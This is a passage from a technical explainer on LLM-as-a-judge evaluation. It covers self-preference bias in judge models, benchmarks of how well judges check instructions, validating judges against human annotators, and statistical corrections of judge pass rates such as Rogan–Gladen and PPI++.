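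Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, tested judges on criteria that code can check, so the correct verdicts were known. For criteria that a response had failed, they counted how often each judge marked them as met. On IFEval, 11 of 12 judges made this mistake more often with their own responses than with those of unrelated models, though most of the differences were small enough to be due to chance. Qwen3 235B had one of the clearer biases, making the mistake about 30% more often with its own responses.

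The bias was much larger on LiveCodeBench, where the judges had to predict whether a program would pass its tests. GPT-5 was 20 times as likely to pass a failing program if it had written the program itself. This could be partly because its own bugs are harder to spot, but most of the gap remained when Pombal and colleagues compared programs of similar difficulty. The bias may not be favouritism in the usual sense, since a model that misread the problem when writing the program could easily misread it again when judging, as described above.

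On HealthBench's more subjective criteria, GPT-5 scored its own responses about 4.6 points out of 100 higher than its general leniency would explain. For Gemma 3 4B, the excess was nearly 11 points, while the Llama models did not strongly favor their own responses. These figures are approximate because the reference was a majority vote of five other judge models, not doctors' verdicts.

Criteria about following instructions produced comparatively little self-preference on HealthBench, which is encouraging for measuring intent match. Criteria that describe a fault produced more. Rewording "the email invents a reason" as "every fact in the email comes from the user" might therefore reduce self-preference, although Pombal and colleagues didn't test this.

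A panel of judges can reduce bias, but it can also be less accurate than its best member. On IFEval, a majority vote of five judges from different families was at least as accurate as its members and less biased, though some bias remained. When Pan and colleagues had four judges mark criteria that people had also marked, the judges' unanimous verdicts were right 96.6% of the time. When the judges disagreed, the majority was right only 69.5% of the time, compared with 79.9% for the best single judge. Sending split decisions to a person makes more sense than letting the majority decide them.

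### How well judges check instructions

*Evaluating Large Language Models at Evaluating Instruction Following* (Zeng, Yu and colleagues, 2023) introduced LLMBar, the first benchmark for judges of instruction following. It pairs a response that follows the instruction with one that departs from it, often subtly. Even the best judges had substantial room for improvement. According to *MCJudgeBench* (2026), a newer test of how well judges verify single constraints, LLMBar showed that differences in style could lead judges to prefer the response that followed the instruction less well.

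Wen, Niu and colleagues (2026) compared LLMBar with their own test, *IF-RewardBench*, and found that LLMBar is now nearly too easy. IF-RewardBench has 842 instructions and 6,011 responses, and people or code checked each response against every constraint. The first two columns below are F1 scores for recognising constraints that a response met and constraints that it broke. The last is the correlation between the judge's ranking of the responses and the correct ranking.

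| Judge | Met constraints | Broken constraints | Ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0.92 | 0.74 | 0.76 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.91 | 0.68 | 0.61 |
| GPT-5.1 | 0.89 | 0.61 | 0.53 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 0.88 | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.75 | 0.30 | 0.09 |

The first column overstates how good the judges are, because responses met about 75% of the constraints and a judge that passed everything would score roughly 0.85. The second column matters more for finding failures.

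Judges did worse when they compared whole responses without a list of constraints. GPT-5-mini's ranking score, for example, fell from 0.52 to 0.46. Newer judges are probably better, but Wen and colleagues also found that responses from stronger models are harder to judge, so the problem may not go away as models improve.

RubricEval shows how much scores can depend on the choice of judge. Three judges scored the same responses from one small model, checking the whole checklist at once without giving explanations. GPT-5.1 found that the responses met 55% of the criteria, while GPT-4o found that they met 80%. When the judges scored one criterion per call and explained their answers, the three scores ranged from 62% to 74%. If different judges scored two models, a difference of a few points is not evidence that one model is better.

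Most of the judges in Pan and colleagues' error analysis were relatively weak at checking whether a response stayed on topic and completed the task, which are both important parts of intent match. RubricEval's overall ranking of judges is less reliable, because OpenAI's o3, which came first on the hard questions with 85%, was also one of the two models that decided the correct answers to those questions. People who checked a sample from the whole benchmark agreed with 85% of its labels.

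#### Keeping relevance apart from truth

Telling a judge to ignore factual errors doesn't guarantee that it will. For ambiguous questions, Zhu and colleagues tell the judge to score only how the response handles the ambiguity, but Hosking and colleagues' human annotators showed a halo effect despite similar instructions. The benchmarks above don't settle whether judge models have the same problem, because they test whether a judge can verify a requirement, not whether a false statement affects its verdict.

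An evaluator can test whether truth affects a judge's intent scores by using pairs of responses that differ only in whether they are true. For the question about when Joe Biden took office and whom he defeated, the judge should pass "He took office on January 20, 2020, after defeating Mitt Romney" for intent match because it gives a date and an opponent, although both are wrong. It should fail "He was vice president under Barack Obama", which is true but gives neither. If the judge passes correct answers more often than their false versions, truth is affecting its scores. Criteria such as "names an opponent" should reduce the problem because they are less likely than "answers the question" to lead the judge to assess accuracy.

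### Checking the judge against people

The evaluator should have people mark a random sample of responses from every model under test, without seeing the judge's verdicts. One way to compare the results is the alternative annotator test, which Calderon, Reichart and Dror proposed in 2025. It checks whether the judge could replace one of the people:

1. At least three people and the judge mark the same responses.
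2. The evaluator sets one person aside and checks, response by response, whether the judge or that person agrees better with the remaining people.
3. The judge wins against that person if it does at least as well on nearly as many responses as the person does. The evaluator chooses in advance how large a shortfall to accept, given that the judge is cheaper, and uses a statistical test to rule out luck.
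4. The evaluator repeats this for each person. The judge passes if it wins against at least half of them.

This is a fairer standard than perfect agreement, which people don't reach either. But a useless judge can meet it if failures are rare. Suppose three people agree that 90 of 100 emails are good and 10 are bad, and the judge passes all 100. It matches the people on 90 emails, while each person matches the others on all 100. If the evaluator accepts a shortfall of up to 20 percentage points, the judge wins against all three people without catching any bad emails. The evaluator should also report how often the judge passes good responses and how often it rejects bad ones.

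Agreement is also inflated when people and the judge grade responses against the same machine-written checklist. Suppose a model turns the landlord request into a checklist and writes "objects to the increase" instead of "asks to delay the increase". A person and a judge who both follow the checklist will pass "please leave the rent as it is" and agree perfectly, even by Cohen's kappa. FaithQA's validation had a similar weakness, because people and GPT-4o applied the same formula. At least some of the people should work from the user's message, or from a record that other people wrote.

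### Correcting the pass rate

Suppose a judge passes 80% of 1,000 responses. On a separate set that people have labelled, it passes 95% of the good responses and rejects 60% of the bad ones, which means that it wrongly passes the other 40%. If *θ* is the true share of good responses, the judge's pass rate should be

0.95*θ* + 0.40(1 − *θ*) = 0.80

Solving for *θ* gives

*θ* = (0.80 − 0.40) ÷ (0.95 − 0.40) = 0.40 ÷ 0.55 ≈ 73%

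About 727 of the 1,000 responses are good. The judge passes 691 of those and 109 of the 273 bad ones, which adds up to 800.

The general formula is

*θ* = (*p* + *q*₀ − 1) ÷ (*q*₁ + *q*₀ − 1)

where *p* is the judge's pass rate, *q*₁ is the share of good responses it passes and *q*₀ is the share of bad responses it rejects. Rogan and Gladen published this correction in 1978 for estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, apply it to judge models.

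This judge's raw scores are too high for models with a true pass rate below about 89% and too low for models above that. They also understate the differences between models, so a true difference of 10 points appears as only 5.5.

#### How many labels it takes

The judge's error rates are themselves estimates, and a small labelled set makes them uncertain. Here are the 95% intervals for the example above, calculated with Lee and colleagues' formula:

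| Labelled responses | Interval for the true pass rate |
|---|---|
| 20 good and 20 bad | 57% to nearly 100% |
| 100 good and 100 bad | 64% to 82% |
| 500 good and 500 bad | 67% to 78% |

An evaluator who ignored the judge's errors would report 80%, give or take 2.5 points, and the interval wouldn't even include 73%.

Having the judge mark more responses barely reduces the margin of error. With 100 good and 100 bad labelled responses, the margin is about 9 points, and it would still be nearly 8 if the judge marked a million responses. Extra verdicts can't remove the uncertainty about the judge's error rates (*From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy*, 2026).

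Human marks alone could give a more precise estimate than this judge. If people marked a random 200 of the model's responses and the evaluator reported the share they passed, the margin of error would be about 6 points. Lee and colleagues similarly found that on Chatbot Arena, where users vote for the better of two responses, human votes alone gave more precise estimates than the correction did with any of the seven judges they tested. On AlpacaEval, which is easier for judges, GPT-4.1-mini was already good enough to make the correction worthwhile.

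A method called PPI++ starts with the people's pass rate and adjusts it using the judge's ratings. Suppose people pass 70% of a random 200 responses, and the judge passes 77% of those but 80% of another 1,000. The 200 were probably slightly worse than average, so the estimate should rise. For this judge, the best adjustment is a bit more than half of the three-point difference, which gives about 72%. The margin of error is about 5 points, smaller than with people alone or the Rogan–Gladen correction. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) reports that *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) compared such methods and also found PPI++ more efficient than Rogan–Gladen.

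PPI++ needs new labels for each model tested, but the Rogan–Gladen correction can reuse one labelled set for every model, even if some models give many more good responses than others, as long as the judge's error rates are the same across models.

### When the correction fails

The correction divides by *q*₁ + *q*₀ − 1, which is 0.55 in the example. This number is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for a judge that can't tell good responses from bad ones. As it approaches 0, small errors in the other numbers cause large errors in the corrected result. This can happen even when the judge's overall accuracy is high. If 95% of a model's responses are good, a judge that passes everything is right 95% of the time, but the correction would require dividing by zero.

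The formula can also give impossible results. If the judge in the example passed 97% of another model's responses, the corrected rate would be 104%. A small excess over 100% could be chance, but a large one suggests that the judge's error rates differ for that model.

Error rates that differ between models are the bigger danger when comparing them, because the result may look reasonable. Suppose a second model is also right 73% of the time, but its bad responses are more polished, so the judge rejects only 40% of them instead of 60%. The judge then passes 85% of its responses. Correcting that score with the first model's error rates gives 83%. The correction therefore widens the apparent gap between two equally good models from about five points to ten.

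Fiedler found real cases of this by comparing Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B on exam questions with known answers. The table shows Gemma's lead in percentage points, with Mistral Large as the judge.

| | Maths | Biology |
|---|---|---|
| True difference | +0.3 | +4.8 |
| Raw judge scores | −4.6 | −12.7 |
| Corrected with shared error rates | −8.9 | −33.0 |
| Corrected with each model's own error rates | −3.7 | −0.2 |
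| PPI++ | −0.9 | +14.9 |

Gemma was better at biology, but the raw scores and the shared correction both put Qwen ahead, with intervals that excluded a tie. The judge barely distinguished Gemma's right answers from its wrong ones (*q*₁ + *q*₀ − 1 was 0.09), but did moderately well with Qwen's (0.38). Using each model's own error rates removed the false confidence in Qwen's lead, but the interval, −64 to +53 points, was too wide to show which model was better. PPI++ correctly put Gemma ahead but overestimated its lead.

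In biology, the judge's error rates clearly differed between the two models, which was a reason to distrust a shared correction. The difference in maths wasn't significant, but the shared correction still turned a near tie into an apparent win for Qwen. A close result therefore needs separate labels for each model, even when the error rates look similar.

The labelled responses must also resemble the ones the judge will mark. Deleting "until June" from good emails produces as many bad examples as the evaluator wants, but a judge may catch those deletions more easily than the mistakes models really make, such as asking for "a short extension into early summer". The correction would then use too high a rejection rate for bad responses, and the corrected pass rate would be too high. A random sample of real responses takes longer to label, especially when few of them are bad, but it gives error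 rates that apply to the models under test.
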